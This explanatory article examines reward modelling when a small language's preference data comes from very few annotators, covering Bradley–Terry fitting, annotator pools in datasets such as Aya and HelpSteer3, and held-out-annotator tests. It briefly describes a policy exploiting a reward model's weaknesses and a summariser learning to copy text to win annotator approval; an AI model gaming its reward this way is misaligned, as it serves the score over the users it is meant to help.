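# Reward modelling when a language's preference data comes from very few annotators

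## What is a reward model, and what do annotators contribute to it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's answers. Human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers they chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022.

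RLHF is one stage in making a chat assistant. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training into three kinds: instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference fine-tuning is largely about style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. No program can check whether a greeting is too stiff for its recipient, so a speaker of the language has to judge.

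An annotator is a person who judges which of two or more model answers is better. The people whose judgements make up a language's preference data are its annotator pool. In many small languages the pool is a handful of people, sometimes one or two, with their own tastes, dialects and lapses of attention. A reward model trained on their judgements is a model of those people's choices. Whether it also reflects what the wider community would prefer depends on how the training works.

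### One preference pair, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks, in a small language, how to renew a fishing licence. The language model writes two answers, one in full sentences with the polite form of "you" and the other in the familiar form, in the style of a text message. An annotator picks the formal one. The prompt, the two answers and the label that records the choice make up a preference pair.

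Projects often collect several preference pairs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method became the foundation for later RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one person who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together as one training example.

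The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Since the annotator chose the formal answer about the fishing licence, training raises its score relative to the familiar one. Training changes weights that the reward model uses for every prompt, so this one choice can also shift the scores of formal and familiar answers to questions about school fees or vaccinations.

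Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Annotators take no part in this stage; for example, the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used had no human labels, so the annotators' preferences reached the policy only through r.

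### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, it concerned contests between players, whose ability stays fixed while the outcome of any one game is partly luck. In a reward model, answers take the place of players. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

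P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 1.3 and r(B) is 0.8, the difference is 0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A 62% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training runs this reasoning backwards and looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, a sum over all preference pairs i:

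ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ) )

With a difference of 0.5, a pair adds log 0.62, or −0.47, to the sum if the annotator chose A, and log 0.38, or −0.97, if the annotator chose B. Over many similar pairs, the sum is largest when the predicted share matches the observed share, so if annotators choose the formal answer in 62 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting difference is 0.5. This is the same whether all of them lean slightly towards the formal answer or 62 people strongly prefer it and 38 strongly prefer the other.

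Because the formula contains only the difference between two rewards, the data can determine only differences. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy even if they differ by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, as long as it depends only on the prompt. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that answers written by their contractors scored 0 on average.

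*ResponseRank* (2025) takes a further condition from the classical theory, that scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect. In language-model training, the same answer rarely appears twice, so answers have to be connected through features they share.

A reward also has no built-in threshold for an acceptable answer. An annotator who thinks both answers sound like bad translations may still have to pick one, and the preference data then includes their choice but not their judgment that both were bad. This could happen often in a language that the model writes poorly.

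### What the policy optimises

The standard objective for training the policy has two parts:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( policy ‖ starting model )

The first part is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The KL coefficient λ, which many papers write as β or τ, sets how strong the penalty is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the penalty is there because a learned reward is imperfect, and without a restraint the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

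This objective has an exact solution: the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the formal and the familiar answer about the licence, and the formal answer's reward is 0.5 higher. With λ at 1, the best policy picks the formal answer over the familiar one 62% of the time, the same share as in the annotators' choices. With λ at 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time.

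Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution to express an answer's reward as λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can maximise the likelihood by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood to the same pairs, so it treats annotators the same way.

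### Interchangeable annotators

Each term of the log-likelihood contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the identity of the annotator who chose. Swapping any two annotators' names throughout the dataset therefore leaves the fitted reward model unchanged. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Under that assumption, a disagreement between two people is the same kind of event as one person answering differently on different days.

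MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, was built on an explicit version of the assumption, that annotators within a group do not vary. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair, so Jha (2026) could test this in *Whose Gold?*. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Over the whole dataset, that figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties are broken. Yet both groups ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order, because the disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

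Jha conjectures, without testing it, that reward-model training is more exposed to individual annotators' quirks because it uses labels pair by pair. Some of these quirks should still cancel out when many annotators judge similar pairs, but with a single annotator, no one else's labels can offset them.

Annotators differ in at least two ways that matter for a small language. They differ in reliability, meaning how closely their labels match what they would say after careful thought, which depends on expertise, attention and consistency. They also differ in taste, even when they are all careful. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that some people value detailed explanations while others favour strict refusals of risky requests, and one label reduces all such considerations to a single choice. Written guidelines do not remove these differences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025)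 reports that even with a structured protocol, individual biases and differing expectations about tone and informativeness left some preferences ill-defined or far from universal.

The variety of a language that annotators speak can also affect their judgments. When annotators checked the Indonesian sentences in *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test set for hate-speech detection, those from Jakarta found the word "dan" ("and") too formal, while those from Surabaya found it unremarkable. Builders of Arabic datasets commonly recruit annotators without regard to dialect. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which annotators judged sarcasm more accurately and hate speech more leniently in their own dialect.

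People who speak a dialect also don't necessarily want a machine to use it. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers compared user-style and assistant-style replies in their own dialect. They strongly preferred the assistant style, and one of them called the user-style reply "too informal" for the role.

A hypothetical example shows how the Bradley–Terry model handles such differences. Three speakers each judge many pairs like the two licence answers. A schoolteacher prefers formality in all writing and picks the formal answer nine times out of ten. A nurse has the same preference but labels after night shifts and guesses on three pairs out of four. A boatbuilder from the islands labels carefully and consistently, and seldom picks the formal answer because the polite "you" is reserved for sermons in the boatbuilder's variety of the language.

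| Whose labels | How often the formal answer wins | Fitted reward difference, formal minus familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Nurse only | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boatbuilder only | 20% | −1.39 |
| All three in equal shares | 57% | 0.27 |

The nurse's labels understate a strong preference, while the boatbuilder's labels accurately reflect an opposite one. The pooled value of 0.27 describes none of the three annotators, and a pool of people who all very slightly preferred formality would produce the same number. Nobody can tell these situations apart without further information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind them. Statistical models with a term for each annotator need labels linked to annotators' identities, and not every dataset keeps those links. HelpSteer2, a widely used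 dataset, contains only aggregated scores, as Jha found when trying to include it.

### Few labels and few people

A developer who hires only the teacher gets a reward model that heavily favours formality, and one who hires only the boatbuilder gets the reverse. Collecting more labels from the same person does not correct this. A shortage of annotators is therefore a different problem from a shortage of labels, though small languages often have both.

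More labels reduce the noise that chance adds to an estimate, but an estimate based on only a few people can be very precise and still be wrong for the community. Suppose that a community consists in equal parts of people who choose like the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder, and that its pooled choices imply a reward difference of 0.27. If the teacher labels 10,000 pairs of this kind, the fitted difference settles at about 2.20, with a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly two units too high for the community. If 300 people chosen at random from the community give one label each, the estimate falls around 0.27, with a standard error of 0.12. The teacher's distance from the community's value is an idiosyncrasy, a stable difference between one annotator's preferences and the community average, and it stays the same size however many pairs the teacher labels.

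Even in English, some datasets come from very few annotators who each label many items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses two collections of sentence pairs, each labelled by four recurring annotators who supplied hundreds of annotations apiece. A larger pool can also hide disagreement if no two people judge the same item. InstructGPT used roughly 40 contractors, but most comparisons received only one label because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple labels per comparison could have shown where the contractors disagreed. The number of preference pairs in a dataset does not indicate how many people labelled them or how often those people judged the same pairs. Lambert still lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a given population as an open question.

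## How few annotators do small languages have?

One of the most detailed public counts of contributors per language comes from the Aya project, in which volunteers wrote prompts and answers instead of comparing answers. Over about a year, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports a finished collection of 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor.

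Singh and colleagues found no direct correlation between a language's number of annotators and its number of entries. Malagasy had the most entries, 14,597, and its volunteers shared the work relatively evenly. One volunteer, who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, misunderstood the format and submitted extracts from a text as prompts and their continuations as answers. In a language with few other contributors, a misunderstanding like this can affect much of the dataset.

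Aya relied on volunteers to rate and edit each other's work in their language, but in Zulu and Sindhi one person wrote and edited all the entries. Even a pool of 15 volunteers was not a representative sample of the community. More than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were between 18 and 35, about 68% were men, and only 6.6% named a dialect they spoke.

Developers use data like Aya's for instruction fine-tuning, which comes before preference fine-tuning, so a model can pick up one writer's habits before anyone compares two answers.

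OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023, collected preferences by asking volunteers to rank alternative answers to the same prompt. The volunteers also wrote messages and rated them for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) count more than 13,500 volunteers, 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. English and Spanish dominate the dataset, and a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of it, so the average of almost 400 volunteers per language is misleading. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community.

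### Iceland's 40 volunteers

Zulu and Sindhi each have millions of speakers. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, yet in early 2023 it had 40 volunteers giving feedback on GPT-4's Icelandic. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, who runs the Icelandic language-technology company Miðeind, had assembled them. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, GPT-4 wrote four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal answer. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the volunteers had been working for "the past few weeks", according to *Head start for Icelandic*, by Iceland's Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education.

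In this procedure, choosing one answer out of four gives three preference pairs, with the chosen answer preferred to each of the others. Editing the chosen answer gives an example for instruction fine-tuning. OpenAI calls the whole process RLHF, but its account does not separate the effect of the choices from that of the edited answers.

OpenAI also states that RLHF "produces results with just 100 examples", which would help small languages, but it gives no scores from before and after the training. It instead compares the training with an earlier attempt by Þorsteinsson's team to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, which had disappointing results. GPT-4 wrote far better Icelandic than its predecessors even before this training, so the two attempts differed in the model as well as in the method and the number of examples.

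A hundred examples may well be enough to get a model to use Icelandic it has already learned, but they are too few to measure a community's preferences precisely. If 100 randomly chosen Icelanders each judged one pair and 62 preferred the formal answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the community that prefers it would run from about 52% to 72%. That interval covers only one question, and there are many to settle for a chat assistant.

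After the first round of training, GPT-4 still made mistakes. In OpenAI's own example, an answer about babies napping outdoors in prams needed several corrections to its grammar and spelling. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), describes the RLHF work as a way to estimate how much effort a small language would need. The next stage relied much more on text. Icelandic organisations made more than 4 billion words available to OpenAI, which used high-quality Icelandic data in GPT-4 Turbo and later models. OpenAI also gave GPT-4o a larger and more multilingual vocabulary of word fragments. Miðeind's benchmarks showed gradual improvement with each update, but the ministry gives no separate figure for the 40 volunteers' contribution.

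### What filtering does to agreement

Commercial projects can recruit many more people. More than 6,400 paid annotators in 77 countries and regions took part in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons of two answers. Its multilingual part has 8,063 comparisons in 13 widely used languages. Chinese makes up 30.2% of these, and Indonesian has the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. Yet Indonesian is not a small language. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian alone, reports that the language has over 200 million speakers.

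Wang and colleagues do not break the 6,400 annotators down by language. They list the countries where annotators were, and 1.9% of annotators in the multilingual part were in Indonesia, but they do not give the total number for that part. Each comparison needed at least three annotators, so the Indonesian labels could come from as few as three people or from several hundred.

The dataset's reported agreement is high, and the filtering that came before it explains some of this. Three to five people labelled each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also mark neither response as valid, in which case NVIDIA removed the pair. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than 2. They then averaged the three labels and rounded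 the result. Some invented labels show the effect:

| Labels for one pair | What the procedure does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | Keeps 1, 2 and 2 | Response 2 is better |
| −3, 1, 2 | Discards the pair | No data |
| −1, 1, 1 | Averages to 0.33 and rounds to 0 | A tie, which reward-model training leaves out |

In the top row, two of the five people preferred response 1, but the final dataset shows three people agreeing almost perfectly that response 2 is better.

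Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857 for the multilingual part. This statistic is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit the high values to careful recruitment, quality control and the filtering.

Filtering can produce a high kappa without any real agreement. Suppose three annotators pick one of the six labels at random for every pair, so their true kappa is 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of three labels, 60 have a spread of 2 or less and pass the filter. Among these 60, the average squared difference between two annotators' labels is 1.47. If the same labels were paired at random, it would be 8.60. Kappa after filtering is therefore 1 − 1.47/8.60, or about 0.83.

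A kappa of 0.857 after filtering is weak evidence of how much NVIDIA's annotators agreed before filtering, though nothing suggests that they guessed. The share of pairs that the filter removes would be more informative. If the labels were random, it would remove 72% of pairs.

The discarded pairs may matter most for a small language. If the teacher and the nurse from the earlier example scored the formal licence answer 2 and 1, and the boatbuilder scored it −2, the filter would discard the pair. The dataset would then not show that speakers disagree about the polite "you".

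The companies that supplied the annotators may also have affected the labels. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and coding parts, where labels cluster around −2 and 2. A company called Translated managed those for the multilingual part, where labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the answers differed less. But the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels still cluster around −2 and 2, so the origin of the prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

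One company, Translated, handled all the multilingual work, so we can't tell from these data whether speakers of other languages have milder preferences or Translated's annotators used the scale more cautiously. Either way, labels close to 0 are more likely to average to a tie, and reward-model training leaves ties out. The multilingual part therefore probably loses a larger share of its comparisons than the other parts.

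### Headcounts in newer datasets

Some datasets from 2025 and 2026 report how many people annotated each language, but the number can be hard to interpret. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) has roughly 140 pairs of answers in each of 47 language varieties, including Danish, Croatian and Kenyan Swahili. Annotators rated the two answers in each pair side by side from 1 to 5. The appendix describes three annotators per language from an outside company, plus one specially trained expert in 43 of the languages, for a total of 184 people. But the main text gives a total of 1,934 annotators across four aspects of quality, such as fluency and tone.

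Counting the same people once for each aspect does not explain the gap, because 184 people could then appear at most 736 times. "Three per language" may mean three people per pair, drawn from a larger group, in which case Danish as a whole may have had dozens of judges. If the appendix is literally correct, four people supplied all the Danish ratings. The agreement score for Danish, 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, is compatible with both possibilities.

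*MENLO* also shows that agreement depends on instructions. In a pilot, the researchers rated how well answers suited the local culture and tone in five languages they spoke, and struggled to agree. After they refined the prompts and made the guidelines more concrete, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% on average, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Clearer guidelines can remove misunderstandings, but they can also lead annotators to apply the researchers' idea of a suitable tone instead of their own, and a higher agreement score does not show which happened.

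Other projects use as few as one speaker per language. *I play of the cello* (2026) tests whether multilingual models carry sentence patterns from one language into another, as the title does. For each language, at least one native speaker with expertise in language technology marked which of two sentences sounded better, one using the native pattern and the other a borrowed one. When an annotator preferred the borrowed pattern, the team generally took this to mean that the pair needed revision. This makes sense for a test of grammar, because the native pattern is by definition the one that speakers conventionally prefer. But when a language has only one annotator, the team cannot easily tell a badly written pair from a speaker with unusual habits.

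Some preference datasets involve no human comparisons, though they can still be large and useful. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project to build language tutors for African languages, used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to generate the preferred answers and small Llama and Gemma models to generate the rejected ones. The labels record which model wrote each answer.

At the other extreme is French. The French government runs a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026, *compar:IA* (2026) had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. The site's visitors are not a random sample of French speakers, but no single annotator is likely to dominate the votes.

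### Three annotators of Irish

The members of a very small annotator pool may differ so much that none can replace another. *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (Walsh, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) used three annotators, who scored two-word Irish expressions rather than comparing answers. The scores ran from 0 to 5 according to how far an expression's meaning follows from its parts. *Mac tíre*, literally "son of land", means "wolf" and scores 0, while *mac dearthár*, "son of a brother", means "nephew" and scores 5.

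All three annotators had learned Irish as a second language or spoke it at a high but not native level. One was at C2, the top level of the European scale, and did not speak a traditional regional variety. Another, also at C2, spoke the Irish of Connemara in the west and was comparable to a native speaker. The third was at B2, two levels lower, and spoke the Irish of Munster in the south. They also differed in linguistic training.

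In three pilot rounds, the weighted kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. No pair consistently agreed the most. The C2 speaker without a regional variety and the Munster speaker had the highest agreement of any pair in the first round, 0.64, and almost the lowest in the second, 0.31. The score from one round would have been a poor guide to how well either could stand in for the other.

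Some disagreements came from differences in what the annotators knew. Judging the Irish term for "machine translation", for example, requires knowledge of the field. In another case, annotators read *i riocht éan* as containing a compound with *éan* ("bird"), although *i riocht* is a fixed expression that works as a preposition. Walsh and colleagues responded by asking annotators to record how familiar they were with each expression. One of their two sources is a collection of folklore that schoolchildren wrote down in the 1930s. It contains dialect and non-standard spelling, so familiarity with a region also matters there.

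These three annotators are not interchangeable. If the Munster speaker left, the project would lose its only source of judgements from that dialect. Because the three differ in dialect, proficiency and training all at once, it is also impossible to tell which difference caused a given disagreement. To separate these effects, Walsh and colleagues would need several speakers of each dialect at each level, which is more annotators than they could find.

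### Why pools stay small

The number of people who speak a language limits how many annotators it can have, but few languages come close to that limit. Iceland found 40 volunteers because its president, its government and a local company had all supported the effort. Zulu and Sindhi have many times more speakers than Icelandic, but had one Aya annotator each. The number of annotators depends more on how many speakers a project can reach, and how many of those are able and willing to do the work.

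Ordinary technical choices can exclude people. Aya at first required an account with Discord, a chat service that was inaccessible or little used in some countries, and its organisers later allowed Google accounts too. About 46% of Aya's users worked on a phone. Researchers also tend to recruit the speakers nearest to them. *CARE* (2025), a dataset of preferences about cultural questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, used international college students as annotators, apart from five Japanese workers who had lived abroad. All were native speakers, but their sense of what is customary at home may differ from that of people who never left.

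Annotation also requires skills that many fluent speakers have never needed to learn. Most native speakers of Irish live in scattered rural areas, and Walsh and colleagues found that these speakers lacked the linguistic expertise needed to score compounds for their study. The people who had it were mostly learners. Comparing two chatbot answers takes less training, but annotators still need to read long texts carefully in a language that some of them may mainly speak rather than read.

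Volunteers also lose interest. Aya's annotators tended to be very active just after joining and then drift away. They contributed on five days on average, and only a small fraction stayed for the whole year. This makes a small pool even smaller. If 14 volunteers each work for five days and a fifteenth works at the same pace for 100, the fifteenth supplies 59% of the data. Aya set no quotas, and both Aya and OpenAssistant awarded points and published leaderboards. Such rewards help keep people involved but may also encourage the most active contributors to do still more.

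Singh and colleagues suggest further reasons why some regions contributed much less than others. Unpaid work is harder for some people to take on, and cultures differ in their attitudes to sharing data. Speakers' views of how well current technology serves their language may also affect how much they contribute.

Paying annotators helps with some of this, but each additional person adds recruitment and training costs. *CARE* paid 18 dollars an hour, and an hour of labelling costs the same however many people share the work. For *MENLO*, every expert annotator went through screening, a 30-minute language interview, live training sessions and practice tests with a pass mark of 80%. With roughly 140 pairs to label in each language variety, it is much cheaper to prepare three or four people than thirty.

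A company can hope to recover such costs from sales if the language is widely spoken. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs argues that many small languages have too small a market for this and need other funding. The Icelandic government paid the full cost of core language-technology projects and offered to refund half of companies' eligible development costs.

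## Does a reward model learn the community's preferences or its annotators'?

When a language has only a few annotators, a reward model may learn their personal tastes along with the preferences that most speakers share. Researchers can estimate how much of the model's accuracy depends on particular annotators by testing it on the preferences of people who did not label its training data. When OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the reward model kept most of its accuracy. But InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, and there is little reason to expect the same result with three.

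### Four parts of a label

An annotator's label depends on what the community as a whole prefers, the annotator's own stable taste, the annotator's state that day, and chance. State covers anything temporary, such as tiredness, mood or what the person has just been reading. In Bradley–Terry terms, community preference, taste and state together set the reward difference, and chance then decides which answer the person picks:

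P(annotator a picks A over B on day t) = σ(m + bₐ + sₐₜ)

In this formula, m is the community's reward difference between the two answers, bₐ is the annotator's stable departure from it (the idiosyncrasy), and sₐₜ is a further departure on that day. For the teacher in the earlier example, m is 0.27 and b is 1.93. Their sum, 2.20, gives a 90% chance of picking the formal answer. Suppose that after a week of marking stiff school essays, the teacher is tired of formality and s is −0.80. The chance drops to 80%, and the teacher may still pick either answer.

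Nobody can split a single label into these parts, but comparing labels on the same preference pair helps:

| Who gave the two labels | What can make them differ |
|---|---|
| The same person on the same day | Chance |
| The same person on different days | State and chance |
| Different people | Taste, state and chance |

Having an annotator label the same item twice is informative only if they don't remember their first answer. Comparisons within a pool of annotators can't reveal a taste that they all share but the wider community doesn't. If every annotator for a language is a university student, students' tastes will look like the community's preferences.

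### Tests on unseen annotators

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs that they kept out of its training. If the same annotators labelled both sets, a model that has learned one annotator's taste for formality scores higher for it, because that annotator's labels in the test set show the same taste. In a held-out-annotator test, the developer instead keeps all of certain annotators' labels out of training and tests the model on those.

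*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) compared the two kinds of test on three language-understanding datasets whose annotators wrote the examples themselves. For MNLI, 380 people wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote multiple-choice science questions, and for CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote questions about everyday knowledge. In both question datasets, a few people wrote most of the examples.

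The researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model at the time, with and without a code identifying each example's writer. They also tested it on examples from groups of five minor contributors whose examples it had never seen, and compared the results with those on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with writer's code | Change on unseen writers, in percentage points (range over five groups) |
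|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The gain from the code in CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance, but BERT could often tell from the text alone who had written an example. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 at recognising CommonsenseQA's five most prolific writers, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Its scores on MNLI were below 0.5.

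Geva and colleagues checked whether unseen writers had just written harder questions. For each of a dataset's five most prolific writers, they moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. In both question datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were only harder. In MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few writers, accuracy hardly changed.

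These results apply only partly to preference data. An annotator who chooses between two machine-written answers writes nothing that a model could recognise, so a model can learn the annotator's habits only from the choices. But some projects also collect annotators' own writing. Iceland's volunteers edited the answers they chose, and OpenAssistant's wrote prompts and answers as well as ranking them.

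Ouyang and colleagues ran a held-out-annotator test on InstructGPT's preference labels. They divided the annotators into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and did this for each group in turn. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the two figures. The main text describes the held-out result as a small decrease, which only makes sense in this order.)

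Guessing would give 50%, so about seven-eighths of the improvement over guessing carried over to new people. Even a perfect model of the pool's majority preference could not have predicted every label, because two annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time. If that figure is typical of the test data, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right between 73% of the time, if the disagreement was concentrated in a few pairs, and 84%, if it was spread evenly.

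This is less reassuring for a small language. Each of these reward models learned from roughly 30 people, and many of their individual tastes had offset one another. OpenAI also screened candidates by having them rank several answers to the same prompts. It favoured those who agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, which made people with unusual tastes less likely to join the pool. The annotators then worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Some of what carried over to the held-out group may therefore be OpenAI's idea of a good answer.

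The pool was culturally mixed, which strengthens the result. The 19 annotators who answered a survey included Filipinos, Bangladeshis, Americans and Albanians. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate, unscreened group through the same companies, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. But InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions. People with quite different tastes can agree on a gap that large and may still disagree about finer choices, such as which form of "you" suits a question about a fishing licence.

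### What agreement and majority votes can show

If disagreement between annotators were mostly chance, a few extra labels per pair would remove much of it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from an earlier OpenAI project in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Two annotators agreed 72% of the time. For comparisons that enough people had judged, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

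If each annotator had agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that annotators tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Those comparisons may have been close calls, or the annotators may have shared a preference that the researchers did not.

The researchers also disagreed among themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can correct oversights or lead one person to give way to another. Either way, people's first choices often differed from their settled opinions.

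Leaving out annotators with low agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators were less confident about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Even a careless or unusual annotator's labels contain some information about what everyone prefers.

Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to match the researchers' judgement, so the 77% figure measures closeness to a small team at OpenAI. They did this because of a problem in a 2019 study, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model on labels from people who liked summaries that copied the original text. The model learned to copy heavily, and the annotators thought its summaries were good while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Because the annotators shared this taste, testing the model on another annotator from the same pool would probably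 not have exposed the problem. A company that trains all of a language's annotators could also give them a shared taste, as may have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Stable tastes in feedback data

More recent work looks for individual annotators' tastes directly. PRISM, a public dataset, contains conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, who scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained one reward model on the pooled preferences, then fitted a separate formula for each of 1,394 participants to convert the model's output into that person's scores. On scores not used in the fitting, the typical error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

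People's scoring habits are therefore stable enough to help predict their other scores, but this is limited evidence that their tastes differ. Some of the improvement remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's output, so that part came from knowing that some people give higher scores than others. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher than someone else may still prefer the same answers. Raj's formulas almost never change a person's ranking of answers, and they did not improve the prediction of which answer people chose.

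Raj also checked whether six characteristics, including age, region and education, could explain the differences between people. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and how high people scored in general, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Recruiting annotators of different ages and regions therefore may not cover the range of scoring habits. Dialect was not among the six characteristics, so it could still matter in a small language.

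In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) identified features on which the two answers in a pair differ, such as emojis or a cautious tone, and estimated how each feature affects an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. On Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset, they fitted separate weights for each annotator from just a few examples. These weights improved the prediction of the same annotator's other choices, so some of the differences between annotators were stable tastes.

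The same method shows how much preferences depend on the source of the data. Informal language or slang raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, while in PRISM a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points. The two datasets favour opposite styles, even though both are much larger than any a small language is likely to have. The settings differ as well as the people, and a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be unwelcome from an assistant.

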